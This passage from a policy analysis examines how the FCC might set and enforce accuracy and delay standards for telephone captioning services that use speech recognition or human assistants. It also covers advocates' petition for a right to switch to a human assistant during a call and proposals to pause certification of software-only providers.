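The FCC could base an error limit on what providers achieve now or on what users need in order to follow a call. Suppose five providers have error rates of 4, 6, 8, 10 and 17 percent. The average is 9 percent, so two of them would fail a limit set at the average. All five already meet a limit of 17 percent, so it would improve nothing. If research showed that patients need an error rate of 3 percent or less to follow medical advice safely, all five would fail a limit set at that level, and the FCC could not enforce it without closing the service.

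In 2020 the FCC suggested basing the limit on current performance at first, because that would be quicker, and changing it later to reflect users' needs. This is practical because the National Test Lab can measure providers now, while nobody has established how many errors users can tolerate. But a limit based on current performance soon becomes too lenient when technology is improving. Today's speech recognition could easily meet a limit calculated from the captions of 2021. If the FCC instead reset the limit to the average every year, some providers would fail every year, however good captions became.

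The working group that MITRE convened on caption quality agreed unanimously that the FCC should distinguish between what is feasible today and what functional equivalence requires. The FCC should set its limits with that difference in mind and keep revising them to narrow the gap. It could enforce an achievable limit and publish a stricter goal beside it, so that users would know a provider could meet the limit without giving them equal access to the telephone.

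To set the goal, researchers would first have to find out how much error and delay users can tolerate. The working group expected the answer to vary with the severity of a person's hearing loss and the importance of the call.

### Average callers and the worst-served callers

The 2020 draft would limit only a provider's average word error rate (WER). Suppose a company's captions have a WER of 6 percent on nine-tenths of calls and 20 percent on the remaining tenth, where the other party has a strong accent. Its average of 7.4 percent would meet a limit of 8 percent. If the FCC also capped WER at 15 percent for each major group of speakers, the company would fail until it improved its captions for that accent.

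Separate limits for each group require many more test calls, because a handful of calls with each accent would not give a reliable figure. Separate limits can also penalize a company for conditions it does not control. In 2020 the FCC asked whether calls with poor sound should have a different standard. A looser limit for a crackling line would be fair to the provider, which did not cause the noise. But applying the same reasoning to accents would mean accepting worse service for people whose relatives or doctors have those accents.

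Chance also affects the results. A provider whose true error rate is exactly at the limit would fail about half of all tests, because some sets of calls are harder than others. Suppose the limit is 8 percent and a test measures an error rate of 7.5 percent, with a plausible range of 6.5 to 8.5 percent. The provider passes if the FCC has to show that the rate is too high, but fails if the provider has to show that it is low enough, as IDx had to do with its software for diagnosing eye disease. The FCC has asked which statistical methods to use but has not said who should bear the burden of proof. It would make sense to put it on a new company seeking certification, since the company can run more tests if the result is unclear.

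### One limit for people and software

MITRE's working group, which included companies that employ CAs and one that offers both modes, agreed unanimously that the same thresholds should apply to all captioning technologies. The argument is that a user who misreads her doctor's instructions because of a caption error is in equal danger whether a person or a program made the error. A lower standard for software would also reward companies for replacing people, while companies held to a lower standard when they use people could charge the Fund more for worse captions.

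A single delay limit can still favor one method, depending on the number. In results the National Test Lab reported in 2020, the average CA-assisted service had a median delay of more than five seconds in every scenario. A five-second limit would have excluded the typical CA-assisted service, even if the rule didn't mention human assistants. The FCC wrote in 2020 that automatic captioning could deliver text within one or two seconds, and asked providers and users to consider current technology when suggesting a limit.

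Some users want a CA because software cannot understand the person they call, and they may prefer to wait ten seconds for the right words. A strict limit on delay would serve them badly. The FCC could instead set a single maximum delay that careful human captioners can meet, and publish each service's actual speed so that users who care more about speed can choose software. The maximum might not need to be very long, because CAs who correct the software's text are probably faster than those in the lab's 2020 results.

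The FCC also asked in 2026 whether companies that offer both modes should report results for each separately. If they report only a combined figure, good results from one mode can hide bad results from the other. Separate figures would also show whether users who switch to a CA get better captions.

### Who runs the tests

Providers already measure and report their own waiting times for every call. In 2020 the FCC tentatively decided against letting them do the same for accuracy and delay. A waiting time comes directly from a computer log, but an error rate depends on which recordings are chosen and what the scorer counts as a mistake. The FCC would have to supervise every provider's testing, which it thought would burden both itself and the providers.

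As alternatives, the FCC considered doing the testing itself or having the providers jointly choose and supervise an organization to do it. A tester chosen by the providers might know the technology well, but it would work for the companies it judged, and the FCC asked how to keep it independent. In 2026 the FCC reopened the matter and asked whether to rely mainly on an independent tester it chose or to require results from the companies as well.

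Providers' own tests would be more useful as a supplement to outside testing than as the basis for a penalty. A provider can test each software update on the day it arrives, while an outside laboratory may test only once or twice a year. But if a penalty depended on the provider's own tests, the provider would have a strong interest in a good result.

The FCC suggested letting registered users place test calls through the ordinary service to keep companies from recognizing a test. The Fund would pay for these calls like any others. The FCC would not need to build a new testing system, because its National Test Lab has run such comparisons for years.

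### Handing the work to a standards body

The working group's first recommendation, also unanimous, was that the FCC immediately start a formal process through a standards organization accredited by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). ANSI usually leaves the writing of standards to the organizations it accredits, whose procedures must let affected parties take part, prevent one interest from dominating and require a response to objections. For telephone captions, those parties would have to include deaf and hard of hearing users.

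The recommendation has a legal basis in White House Circular A-119, which directs federal agencies to use standards that private bodies have developed by consensus instead of their own, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. MITRE says the FCC would have to define the scope of the standard, choose an organization, ask it to begin, take part in the drafting and keep the result up to date. MITRE also warns that once the process began, the FCC would lose control of it.

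That loss of control is the main argument against the idea. Companies can afford to send engineers to years of meetings that users' organizations often can't afford to attend. The FCC raised the problem of delay in 2020, when it asked whether to adopt temporary limits while a standards body worked. Temporary limits would give companies less reason to prolong the discussion, because they would already have a standard to meet.

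The work could also be divided between a standards body and the FCC. A standards body is well suited to deciding how to choose test calls, count errors and time captions. The FCC could decide how many errors the public should accept, because that depends on what functional equivalence means, and Congress gave the FCC the job of writing the minimum standards. The working group's testing method is detailed enough to serve as a first draft of the technical part.

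There is little sign of progress. The group urged immediate action in its June 2024 report. In January 2026 the FCC cited the report and asked whether questions about IP Relay should go to "a standards body or designated working group". It did not name an organization or announce that it had approached one.

### Canada's limits for live television

From 2012, Canada's broadcasting regulator, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), required live captions on English-language television to average at least 95 percent accuracy over a program and to lag the speech by no more than six seconds on average. The accuracy formula subtracted every wrong, missing or added word, so 95 percent accuracy meant a word error rate (WER) of 5 percent. Broadcasters had to check two programs with live content each month. The CRTC required only 85 percent accuracy for French-language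 television, which suggests that it considered what captioners could achieve in each language.

English-language broadcasters could not consistently reach 95 percent. They also argued that the formula penalized harmless changes. A captioner who shortens "What I would like to do now is go to the weather" to "Now to the weather" leaves out several words but nothing important. Broadcasters, captioning companies and organizations of deaf and hard of hearing viewers worked together on a trial of the NER model, which deducts more for errors that do more harm to the meaning.

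In 2019 the CRTC replaced the old limit with a score of 98 percent on a Canadian version of NER. The higher number is not necessarily stricter, because the two scales measure different things. Ten minutes of speech at 150 words a minute contains 1,500 words, so a score of 98 percent allows deductions of 30 points. That could mean 30 serious errors at one point each or 120 minor ones at a quarter of a point each. A program could therefore pass with captions that contained false information every 20 seconds, although a real program would have a mixture of errors.

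The Canadian experience supports setting a number early and expecting to revise it. The first limit lasted seven years, and the attempt to meet it exposed a fault in the measure. Broadcasters and viewers then had a specific rule to argue about and results to compare. The Canadian experience also shows the risk of choosing a limit that the industry cannot meet. The figure would not transfer well to telephones. Television presenters usually speak clearly into good microphones, and a viewer does not have to answer them. In the National Test Lab's 2020 results, the average CA-assisted telephone service would have exceeded a 5 percent WER limit in every scenario.

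The FCC has had quality rules for American television captions since 2014, but they set no numerical standard. Captions must be accurate, complete, in time with the speech and placed where they do not cover important parts of the picture. The FCC allows more leeway for live programs. In July 2019, several organizations of deaf and hard of hearing people, joined by academic researchers, petitioned it to adopt measurable standards for live captions and to address broadcasters' growing use of ASR. The FCC asked for comments that year but has not resolved the petition. It used general wording again in 2024, when it required video conferencing services to offer captions that are accurate and synchronized with the speech.

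A generally worded standard does not become outdated, and a company cannot tune its product to a particular test while neglecting everything else. But a company accused of inaccurate captions can always reply that some errors are inevitable. Without a number or an agreed test, the FCC would have to argue in every case about what "accurate" or "competent" means.

### Penalties for bad captions

The FCC can already suspend or revoke a relay provider's certification, and it can refuse to pay for calls that break its rules. These powers work best against fraud or a clear violation, such as billing for calls that never took place. To use them against poor captions, the FCC would have to show that the captions fell below "competent".

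In 2020 the FCC suggested several penalties to go with its proposed limits. It could retest a failing service every week and withhold payment until the service passed, or first give the company time to fix the problem. At the 2026-27 rate of $0.95 a minute, a company that used software to caption a million minutes a week would lose $950,000 for each week it failed. That would be a strong incentive to improve, but a small company might run out of money first.

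The FCC's "compliance ladder" for television captions is a gentler model. When the FCC finds a pattern of poor captions, the broadcaster or distributor has 30 days to explain what it has done about them. If the problem continues, the company must submit a plan with specific measures, carry out spot checks and report the results after 180 days. The FCC considers fines or other enforcement only if the plan fails. This suits a fault that takes time to correct, but relay users could have bad captions for most of a year while the company went through the steps.

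For IP Relay, the FCC asked in 2026 whether it should require a failing company to submit a corrective plan for approval, withhold or reduce its payments, and make tests part of certification and renewal. The reduction could grow with the amount by which a company exceeds the limit. Testing only at renewal would be too infrequent, because full certification lasts five years and a company may change its ASR supplier several times in that time. Providers must already notify the FCC of substantive changes to their service, and the FCC could require a new test when they do.

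Publishing test results might be as effective as a fine in a market where users can easily change providers. In 2020 the FCC proposed posting each company's results on its website, which could let people compare error rates for medical calls before choosing a captioning app. It also considered letting users rate their calls, although ratings would be less reliable than tests because users cannot see every error. In 2026 it suggested a public dashboard for IP Relay.

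Revoking a provider's certification protects users from a bad service only if they can move to a better one. Captioned telephone users have several companies to choose from, but in January 2026 only T-Mobile offered CAs for IP Relay. If T-Mobile left the market because it failed an FCC limit on delay that suited software, the country would lose its last human-assisted IP Relay service. The FCC could avoid this by giving the company time to improve and by checking, before it revoked a certification, whether the remaining providers could serve the same callers.

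## Guaranteeing a human assistant during a call

Even under a strict limit on caption errors, software would fail on some calls. In May 2024, the advocacy organizations Hearing Loss Association of America (HLAA), National Association of the Deaf (NAD) and TDIforAccess (TDI) asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to give users a remedy during such calls. Their petition concerns Internet Protocol Captioned Telephone Service (IP CTS), whose users speak for themselves and read captions of what the other person says. It would require every company that captions these calls by automatic speech recognition (ASR) to let users choose a communications assistant (CA) at the start of a call or switch to one at any point.

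The petition also asked the FCC to finish its work on quality limits for captions, and to certify no more software-only companies until it had decided on the switching rule, according to *FCC Seeks Comment on a Petition to Require a Communications Assistant Option* (2024), a notice from Rolka Loube, the company that administers the TRS Fund.

Captioning companies' positions largely matched their commercial interests. Communications Daily's *IP CTS Providers Disagree on Need for Communications Assistant Mandate Request* reported that Hamilton Relay and CaptionCall supported access to a CA, as did Ultratec and CapTel in joint comments. These companies had human captioning businesses, and the rule would raise costs for competitors without CAs. Nagish, which uses only software, opposed the rule. ClearCaptions employs CAs but also opposed it, objecting to a requirement that every company let customers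 choose.

ClearCaptions also argued that the petition came too late because it sought to reopen the FCC's 2018 ruling in favor of software. It wanted the FCC to start with a notice of inquiry, which gathers information without proposing a rule. The petitioners answered in *Reply Comments of Accessibility Organizations* (TDI, NAD and HLAA, 2024) that the FCC had made the 2018 ruling without first publishing a proposal for comment, and that six more years of experience gave it enough evidence to propose a rule now. In its 2024 order on captioning payments, the FCC said it was not prejudging the petition. In January 2026, it cited the petition in a footnote to a question about another relay service but still did not propose the rule.

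### Who can tell that the captions are failing

ClearCaptions' ODIN software decides when to bring in a CA. The company argued that users do not know whether a CA would do better than ASR on a particular call, and that a choice of captioning methods might confuse them, especially older people. TDI, NAD and HLAA replied that users can judge best because they are the ones looking at text they cannot follow. They called it offensive to suggest that all users lack the capacity to ask for help.

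The two sides had different failures in mind. A user can easily tell when captions are nonsense, and she doesn't need to know in advance whether a CA would do better, because she can try one and switch back. But the woman who read that she could take ibuprofen with her blood thinner had no reason to switch to a CA. The petitioners' reply does not cover that case, and ODIN might not catch it either.

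The companies disagreed less about whether some calls need a person. ClearCaptions reported that 89 percent of the ASR calls it evaluated in June 2021 reached 95 percent accuracy, so about one in nine fell short. It said calls with accents, dialects, noise or unusual speech can be difficult for ASR and should go to CAs. Nagish was more skeptical. It reported average accuracy of 95 percent in laboratory tests and pointed out that "CAs can and do make mistakes". The petitioners answered that an average does not show which users get the errors.

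Communications assistants (CAs) kept a larger share of call minutes at companies that let users choose between a CA and the automated service, but that does not show whether users or companies were better at judging when a CA was needed. Users may have asked for CAs they did not need, or companies may have withheld CAs to save money.

### Whether choosing another company is enough

Nagish argued that users already have a choice because those who want a CA can sign up with a company that employs them. The petitioners replied that users cannot change companies during a call. If the captions failed while a doctor was explaining a test result, the patient would have to hang up, call back through another service and hope to reach the doctor again.

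Some users cannot choose their captioning provider. A prison or emergency shelter can register a captioning device for everyone there, and the institution picks the provider. If it picks one that uses only software, residents cannot get a human communications assistant (CA) on that device. TDI, NAD and HLAA expected that the FCC might later extend this kind of registration to nursing homes and hospitals.

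Equipment can also tie a user to one company. The FCC noted in 2024 that the special telephones some providers hand out work only with that provider's service. Most users still got their captions on a landline. People with smartphones can switch more easily by downloading another company's app. In 2021, 61 percent of older Americans had a smartphone.

Nagish's argument works best when the user can predict the problem. For example, a man whose sister has a strong accent can choose a company with communications assistants (CAs) before he calls her. But the petition is mainly about problems that start unexpectedly, and the argument works poorly for those.

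### What happens in a switch

The usefulness of a right to a CA during a call would depend on how companies provided the CA, but the petitioners took no view on how software-only companies should do this. CaptionCall asked the FCC to leave the design to the companies and not to "mandate a specific technical solution, presentation, or placement".

Suppose the doctor puts the patient on speakerphone and her captions become unreadable. She presses a button to ask for a CA, and the company has to find one who is free. If that takes 20 seconds and the doctor speaks at 150 words a minute, he will say another 50 words. The software should keep captioning while she waits, since poor captions are usually better than none. A message that a CA is on the way would let her ask the doctor to pause.

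The FCC's ten-second rule on waiting times would not limit the wait for a caller who asks to switch to a human assistant during a call, because software has already answered that call. A rule on switching would need its own time limit, and companies would have to count requests to switch separately from calls that start with software.

The CA joins without knowing what the conversation is about. If the doctor says "take half of it at night", the CA may not know which drug he means. The last few captions would help, but they are the ones that contain the errors. If the CA starts repeating the doctor's words into speech recognition software, the new captions may lag further behind than the old ones, so a sentence could appear twice or disappear at the changeover. Correcting the existing captions instead avoids this problem, but the CA may struggle to keep up if almost every line needs repair.

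Errors in the captions from before the CA joined stay on the screen. The patient can ask the doctor to repeat what he said, but only if she realizes that she missed something. The company could also hold the last 30 seconds of sound in temporary memory for the CA to replay. Section 225 bans keeping a conversation only after the call ends, so a recording erased before then would probably be lawful. But the doctor would keep talking during the replay, so a CA who listened at one and a half times normal speed would need a minute to catch up, and new captions would be late until then.

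Once the doctor picks up the handset, the patient may want to switch back to software. If she forgets to switch, the Fund keeps paying the higher rate and other callers have one fewer CA available. If the company switches her automatically, she may lose the CA just before the doctor gives her the test results. The company could avoid both problems by asking her before it switches her back.

The company must also record when each part of the call began and ended, because the 2024 order lets it claim the CA rate only for the part when a CA was actively working.

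At least one app, Nagish, already lets callers switch during a call between captioned calling, in which they speak, and Internet Protocol Relay (IP Relay), in which they type. In January, the FCC asked whether such switching makes companies more likely to bill minutes at the wrong rate, and whether software could automatically log which service is in use. A similar log could record when a CA joins and leaves. However, Nagish's users do not have to wait for anyone when they switch, because software provides both services.

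### A user's request or automatic routing

Unlike a button, routing software can respond to a noisy line before the user has read enough to notice a problem, and it can help someone too busy following the conversation to ask for a CA. But if the speech recognition software mistakenly assigns high confidence to "can", a router that relies on that score will not add a CA. The company also decides how bad the captions must be before the router adds one, and it may consider its costs when setting that threshold.

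Automatic routing can also put a stranger on the line without the user asking for one. Some people choose software for its privacy and might prefer a few errors to having another person hear about their illness, so the app should at least tell them when a CA joins and let them refuse.

A simple formula shows what either method can achieve:

remaining failures = *p*(1 − *dh*)

Here *p* is the share of calls on which the software fails, *d* is the chance that someone or something notices the failure, and *h* is the chance that the CA then succeeds. The value of *h* depends partly on whether a CA is free, arrives in time and understands the speaker.

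ClearCaptions' 2021 figure suggests a value of 11 percent for *p*, if a call fails when its accuracy is below 95 percent. Software has improved since then, so the true figure is probably lower now. The other values in this table are invented, with *h* set at 80 percent:

| Who or what can bring in a CA | Share of failures noticed (*d*) | Failed calls left per 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 110 |
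| The user | 50% | 66 |
| Routing software | 60% | 57 |
| Either one, if they notice failures independently | 80% | 40 |

The last row is optimistic because the user and the router would probably both detect a call full of nonsense and both miss a fluent mistake. If the router detected every failure that the user did, also giving the user a button would not catch any more failures, and 57 calls would still fail.

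The user's 50 percent is also an average across failures that are not equally easy to notice. Suppose 60 of the 110 failed calls have garbled captions and the other 50 have fluent but wrong ones, and the user notices 50 of the garbled calls but only five of the fluent ones. If CAs succeed four times in five, 20 garbled calls and 46 fluent ones still fail, so the right to a CA fixes most of the obvious failures but hardly any of the hidden ones.

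In this example, better software would help as much as a right to switch if it cut failures from 110 to 66 per 1,000 calls. Some of that reduction could be in fluent errors, which the button mostly does not fix. As software improves, the button prevents fewer failures. If only ten calls in 1,000 failed, the same user and CA would save four of them.

The formula leaves out the harm done before the CA arrives. It also leaves out users who switch when the software is working well and get worse captions. If that happened on five of the 890 good calls, the user's button would leave 71 bad calls instead of 66. This would not cancel the benefit, but it supports Nagish's point that a CA is not automatically an improvement.

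### Emergency calls and critical translations

A person calling 911 should get a human communications assistant (CA) without having to look for a button. FCC rules already require internet-based relay companies to answer emergency calls before others. A company that offered captioning by both software and CAs could start with software at once and send the next free CA to the call. The caller would get text immediately, and the CA could correct any errors in the captions of the dispatcher's instructions.

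The company would have to add the CA without interrupting the connection. Emergency services also need the caller's location and a number to call back if the line drops. The FCC lets captioning companies recover reasonable costs for connecting 911 calls quickly and sending the location automatically. They can also recover the cost of giving users a telephone number where the service needs one, so the emergency center can call back through the captioning app.

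IP Relay raises a further problem because the caller may be unable to speak. If the synthetic voice mispronounces a street name, an ambulance could go to the wrong address. The FCC asked whether automated IP Relay companies can ensure that users reach 911 and 988, the national suicide and crisis line. It also asked whether emergency access would suffer if these companies no longer had to list users' numbers in the directory that routes relay calls. For 988, adding a CA automatically may be a mistake, since a caller in crisis may not want a third person to listen. The app could let the caller choose whether to add one.

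Section 92.201 of Title 45 of the US Code of Federal Regulations covers health programs that receive federal money, including most hospitals. It requires them to have a qualified human translator review any machine translation when the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the original contains complex, technical or non-literal language.

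This is an approval rule, since a person checks the text before anyone relies on it. Suppose a clinic uses software to translate written instructions for a blood thinner into Spanish, and the translation wrongly allows ibuprofen. The reviewer can compare it with the English original and correct it, even if the Spanish reads well and nobody has noticed a problem. If the doctor gives the same advice by telephone and software captions it wrongly, no rule requires a person to check the caption.

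A caption has to appear within seconds, whereas the translator can take an hour over a page, so the FCC could not copy the health rule by requiring a CA to approve every line of an important call. It could instead require companies to offer a CA at the start of calls to doctors, hospitals and banks, where an error is more likely to be serious. The app would recognize only some of these calls from the number, and users would still have to decide whether the conversation justified having a CA listen.

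The translation requirement took effect in July 2024 as part of a wider rule against discrimination in health care. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity but left the translation requirement in force.

### Fixed costs and hired assistants

Nagish objected that the petition would force every captioning company to set up call centers and hire and train its own CAs. The petitioners replied that companies could buy the service from one another. CaptionCall had offered to work out the technology and commercial terms for supplying CAs wholesale to companies that had none.

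Sharing would make a large difference to small companies because requests for help do not arrive evenly. Suppose each request keeps a CA busy for five minutes on average, and a company wants to answer at least 85 percent of requests within ten seconds. A standard formula for waiting lines, known as Erlang C, gives these staffing levels:

| Average number of callers using a CA at once | CAs needed on duty | Average share of time CAs spend captioning |
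|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 33% |
| 20 | 26 | 77% |

Twenty small companies with one such caller each would need 60 CAs in total if they staffed separately, while a shared pool could serve the same callers with 26. Although these numbers are illustrative, pooling would reduce the number of CAs needed, most of all at night, when each company has few calls.

The Fund pays only for minutes of conversation, so the company bears the cost of waiting time. At $18.38 an hour, the wage that qualifies for the FCC's supplementary payment, a CA must caption about 11 minutes of every hour to cover that wage. Training, supervision and equipment add to the company's costs.

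CaptionCall did not name a wholesale price, but its requests to the FCC give some idea of what it might charge. In the proceeding that led to the 2024 order, it asked for $1.67 a minute for CA-assisted captions, while ClearCaptions asked for $1.58 and Hamilton for $1.78. The Fund now pays $1.45, or $1.68 with the wage supplement, so a company that bought CA-assisted captioning from CaptionCall at $1.67 would make almost nothing even with the supplement. The actual price might be lower, because CaptionCall's figure included equipment costs and a larger profit than the FCC allows.

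A software-only company would also depend on a competitor for part of its service. The competitor might answer its own customers first when CAs were scarce. The FCC could reduce that risk by requiring equal waiting times for both companies' customers or by letting a separate organization run the shared pool.

Finding enough people is probably a smaller problem. The FCC found no lasting shortage of people qualified to caption calls, in contrast to the shortage of sign language interpreters for video relay. But the workforce may keep shrinking as software captions more calls, and communications assistants who seldom caption could lose some of their skill.

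### What companies earn and what more assistants would cost

Software quickly took over most captioning. ASR-only calls rose from an average of 43.5 percent of IP CTS minutes in 2022 to 74.6 percent in 2023, reaching about 85 percent by December 2023. The Fund's single rate at the time gave companies a strong reason to encourage the change, because in 2023 their profit on an ASR-only minute exceeded its cost.

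The FCC has since widened the difference between the two payments each year. The FCC's June 2026 order set the latest rates:

| Fund year | ASR-only, per minute | CA-assisted, per minute | Supplement for higher CA wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024-25 | $1.17 | $1.35 | $0.21 |
| 2025-26 | $1.05 | $1.40 | $0.22 |
| 2026-27 | $0.95 | $1.45 | $0.23 |

The 2024-25 rates began in November 2024. The ASR-only rate will stay at $0.95 until June 2029, while the CA-assisted rate will continue to change with an index of labor costs.

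The petitioners argued that a right to switch would push companies to improve their software, because better captions would mean fewer requests for CAs. That incentive depends on a company earning less from a CA-assisted minute than from an ASR-only one. If costs were still at their 2023 levels, the current rates would leave about $0.35 for an ASR-only minute and $0.41 for a CA-assisted one. Companies expected CA-assisted captions to cost much more in 2024, at $1.32 a minute compared with $0.65 for ASR-only captions. The same rates would then leave $0.30 for an ASR-only minute and $0.13 for a CA-assisted one. The FCC has found that companies tend to overestimate future costs, so the true difference may lie between these two estimates.

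A company with cheap CAs might profit by encouraging people to use them. The FCC worried that a provider could hire CAs to work at home with little training or supervision and collect the higher rate without making the captions noticeably better. It asked for more detailed cost reports and said it could change the rates early if this happened. Records of who requested each switch, and of caption accuracy before and after it, would help expose the practice.

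We can estimate the cost to the Fund of using more CAs from its budget. The FCC expected to need about $787 million for IP CTS in 2025-26 and assumed that 70 percent of CA-assisted minutes would qualify for the wage supplement. If software captioned 85 percent of the minutes, the average payment was about $1.13 per minute, which implies roughly 700 million minutes a year.

Suppose a right to switch moved a tenth of those minutes, or 70 million, from software back to CAs. At the 2026-27 rates, each would cost the Fund an extra $0.50, plus the $0.23 supplement on 70 percent of them:

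70 million × ($0.50 + 0.7 × $0.23) ≈ $46 million a year

That is about 3 percent of the $1.56 billion that telephone companies must contribute to the Fund in 2026-27. If a company passed the whole increase on to its customers, someone with a $50 monthly telephone bill would pay about three cents more. The estimate covers payments for captioned minutes, but not the cost to software-only companies of building a connection to a pool of CAs.

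The benefit of this spending depends on when people switch to a CA. A CA who captions an entire ten-minute call costs the Fund about $6.60 more than software. If the software was failing on half of the calls that people switched, and CAs succeeded on 80 percent of those, each rescued call would cost about $16.50. That seems cheap for a conversation with a doctor but expensive for small talk. The petitioners expected most people to keep using software wherever it worked well, and its share of calls to keep growing as it improved.

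### Whether every IP Relay service should include a person

The footnote mentioning the petition was part of a discussion of IP Relay, in which the FCC asked whether it should act to ensure that human-assisted IP Relay "does not disappear entirely". It asked whether some groups of users still need a CA, or whether software now serves them equally well, even in difficult conditions. It then asked whether every company should have to offer human assistance, or whether the choice between automated and human-assisted services protects users enough.

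The argument from choice is weaker for IP Relay than for captioned calls, because T-Mobile was the only company offering communications assistants when the FCC asked. IP Relay users are also less able to catch an error in the text, and many cannot correct a misunderstanding by voice.

A switch would also be harder to carry out. Automated IP Relay calls bypass the relay center, so the company would have to bring a CA into a call that was not designed for one. The CA would take over both the voice and the text. A doctor who had been listening to a synthetic voice would hear a person instead and might think someone else had joined the call, so the CA would need to explain the change. The captions might also slow down if the CA typed the doctor's replies instead of correcting the software's text.

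Few people use the service, so separate teams of CAs are wasteful, but the total cost is low. The FCC budgeted $11.3 million for IP Relay in 2025-26. At that year's rate of $2.1970 a minute, the budget would pay for about 5.1 million minutes, or an average of ten calls in progress at any moment nationwide. If one caller in ten wanted a CA, the staffing example suggests that three people on duty could usually handle the requests. At the wage that qualifies for the captioning supplement, the three together would cost about $55 an hour, while the Fund would pay about $1,330 an hour for all ten calls at the current rate. Busy hours, training and management would raise the cost, but a shared pool looks affordable.

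The present payment system gives companies little reason to create a human fallback. Because the Fund pays a single rate for IP Relay, a company that added CAs to its automated service would have higher costs and no more income. InnoCaption, which offers automated IP Relay, suggested in June 2026 that the FCC consider separate rates for automated and CA-assisted service, as it already has for captioned calls. The FCC did not take up the suggestion in that month's order, which extended the existing payment formula until June 30, 2027, unless the agency acts sooner.

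The FCC set a May 2026 deadline for final comments on the human option. In a statement published with the proposals, Commissioner Anna Gomez said she wanted to hear from CAs as well as from users and companies. CAs have jobs to protect, but they also know which calls software had trouble with, because companies asked them to take over those calls. They could tell the FCC how often they joined in time to help.

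## Holding automated services back until they meet a standard

The 2024 petition for a right to a communications assistant (CA) also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to stop certifying companies that caption calls by software alone until it had decided on that right. Advocates had asked for similar pauses before. In May 2019, the Clear2Connect Coalition (2019) urged the FCC to set quality standards before certifying its first such company. The FCC certified one a year later. The Clear2Connect Coalition (2020) then opposed any more approvals until outsiders could study MITRE's latest test report, which was six days old.

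The FCC kept certifying companies. The advocates did not oppose automatic speech recognition (ASR) in principle, and the coalition expected software-only captioning to become good enough eventually. They wanted a pause because they believed that callers cannot judge caption quality in advance, errors affect some groups most, there is no agreed test, and automated services displace human ones.

### Choosing a service without test scores

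Captioned calls are free to users, so companies have to compete on quality, but the FCC does not publish figures that would let users compare the companies' quality. The companies' own figures can be hard to interpret. According to TDI's *NexTalk*, one applicant said its software was 90 percent accurate "out of the box" and generally 85 to 95 percent accurate on business calls, but did not explain how it had measured accuracy.

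The coalition expected many older users with poor captions to give up on captioned calls rather than switch providers. It cited evidence from other markets. In Britain, people aged 65 and over were more than twice as likely as younger people to have had the same broadband contract for over ten years. In an American survey, 59 percent of millennials but only 21 percent of older people were inclined to leave a credit card company that had wrongly declined a payment. Older people may well switch less often, but downloading a second free captioning app is easier than leaving a broadband contract. The comparison is better for people who get captions through a special telephone that works with only one provider.

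Television captioning is a closer parallel. The FCC at first relied on competition to produce good captions, then wrote quality rules in 2014 after widespread complaints. But most callers can switch to another captioning app, unlike television viewers, who cannot choose which company captions a program.

Publishing test scores would help callers choose a service without keeping any company out. Scores would not help someone notice a fluent error during a call, but neither would a pause on new companies, because those already in the market use software that can make the same mistakes.

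### Unequal errors

TDI, NAD and HLAA, the organizations behind the 2024 petition, compared average accuracy to the average depth of the sea, because a ship can run aground even in a sea that averages a mile deep. They argued that software does worst with people whose speech differs from standard American English, and that these people are also more likely to live and work in noisy places, which makes the captions even worse.

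The FCC mainly replies that software generally equals or beats the combined results of existing providers on speed or accuracy. This is good evidence about ordinary calls, but it cannot settle a complaint about less ordinary ones, because averages can hide poor results on them. The petitioners' evidence is also incomplete, because the studies of accents and dialects did not test whether a CA would have done better with the same speakers.

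Unequal error rates across groups of speakers are also a weak reason to exclude only new companies. Software-only companies already in the market may have the same problem, and a new company might have trained its software on the accents that the others handle badly. To find out, the FCC would need results for each group of speakers from every company, new and existing.

### The missing test

The FCC has never set a numerical limit on caption errors, whether made by a person or by software. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, told the agency that it needed performance goals for relay services. Human captioners had by then been working without such goals for eight years. A rule excluding any service for which no test existed would have excluded the human services too.

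Supporters of a pause could answer that an unfamiliar technology deserves more caution. In 2018 the FCC's Disability Advisory Committee suggested setting the minimum at the level that CA-based services already achieved, which would apply that caution without waiting for a complete standard. Most of the software the National Test Lab later tested would probably have met that minimum, though Clarity's worst results might not have.

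A pause that ends only when the FCC finishes its standards could also last many years. If the agency had agreed to the coalition's request in 2019, it could not have certified any software-only company by December 2026. The FCC might have worked faster under pressure from waiting applicants. But it took four years to drop an obsolete text-telephone format that nobody wanted to keep, so a pause would need a fixed end date.

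### Losing the human services

The strongest argument for a pause is that displacing CAs is hard to reverse. The FCC can certify a software company later, but if CAs find other work and their call centers close, it cannot quickly bring them back. In 2024 the agency wrote that CA-assisted captioning "may be essential" for a substantial portion of calls.

Software was already captioning most calls when the FCC certified Nagish, Rogervoice and Global Caption in January 2024, so a pause that year would have come too late to prevent most of the change. A pause in 2019 could have prevented it, because even ClearCaptions, which employed communications assistants, needed the FCC's permission to caption calls by software alone.

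The FCC (2024) set separate payment formulas for the two kinds of captioning. This addresses companies' incentive to replace CAs more directly than a ban on new companies would.

The danger is greater in Internet Protocol Relay (IP Relay), where a few more automated competitors might take so many users from T-Mobile's service, the last human-assisted one, that it would no longer be worth running. Even there, a higher rate for human-assisted calls would protect that service more than a pause would, because the two automated companies already in the market could keep taking its users during a pause.

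### The duty to encourage new technology

Section 225, the relay law, limits the FCC's power to hold technology back. The FCC said in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) that its relay rules must encourage the use of existing technology and must not discourage the development of improved technology. The FCC must also make relay available "in the most efficient manner".

Opponents of a pause can cite both duties. In 2026-27 the TRS Fund pays $0.95 per minute for ASR-only captioning and at least $1.45 per minute for CA-assisted captioning, and in the lab's published comparison the software's captions usually appeared sooner. But section 225 also requires functional equivalence. A cheap service is not efficient if people cannot follow it, and the coalition argued that paying for such a service would waste the Fund's money.

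TDI and the FCC use different tests of whether software is ready. When Sprint, then a relay provider, asked the FCC to reconsider its 2018 ruling, TDI supported the request and said software should be held back until it fully equaled existing services in quality, privacy and reliability. Software that was five seconds faster but slightly less accurate would fail that test. It would pass the FCC's test, which compares services on speed or accuracy. Neither test reflects how much accuracy users would give up for speed, which researchers have yet to establish.

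Whether a pause discourages development depends on its terms. A company has little reason to spend money on a product it may never be allowed to sell. If the pause lasted six months and the FCC published the score applicants would need, companies would have a target to work toward. Section 225 requires the FCC to write minimum standards, so it clearly allows a threshold. An indefinite ban on new automated services would be much harder to reconcile with the statute.

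### Existing users, new users and competitors

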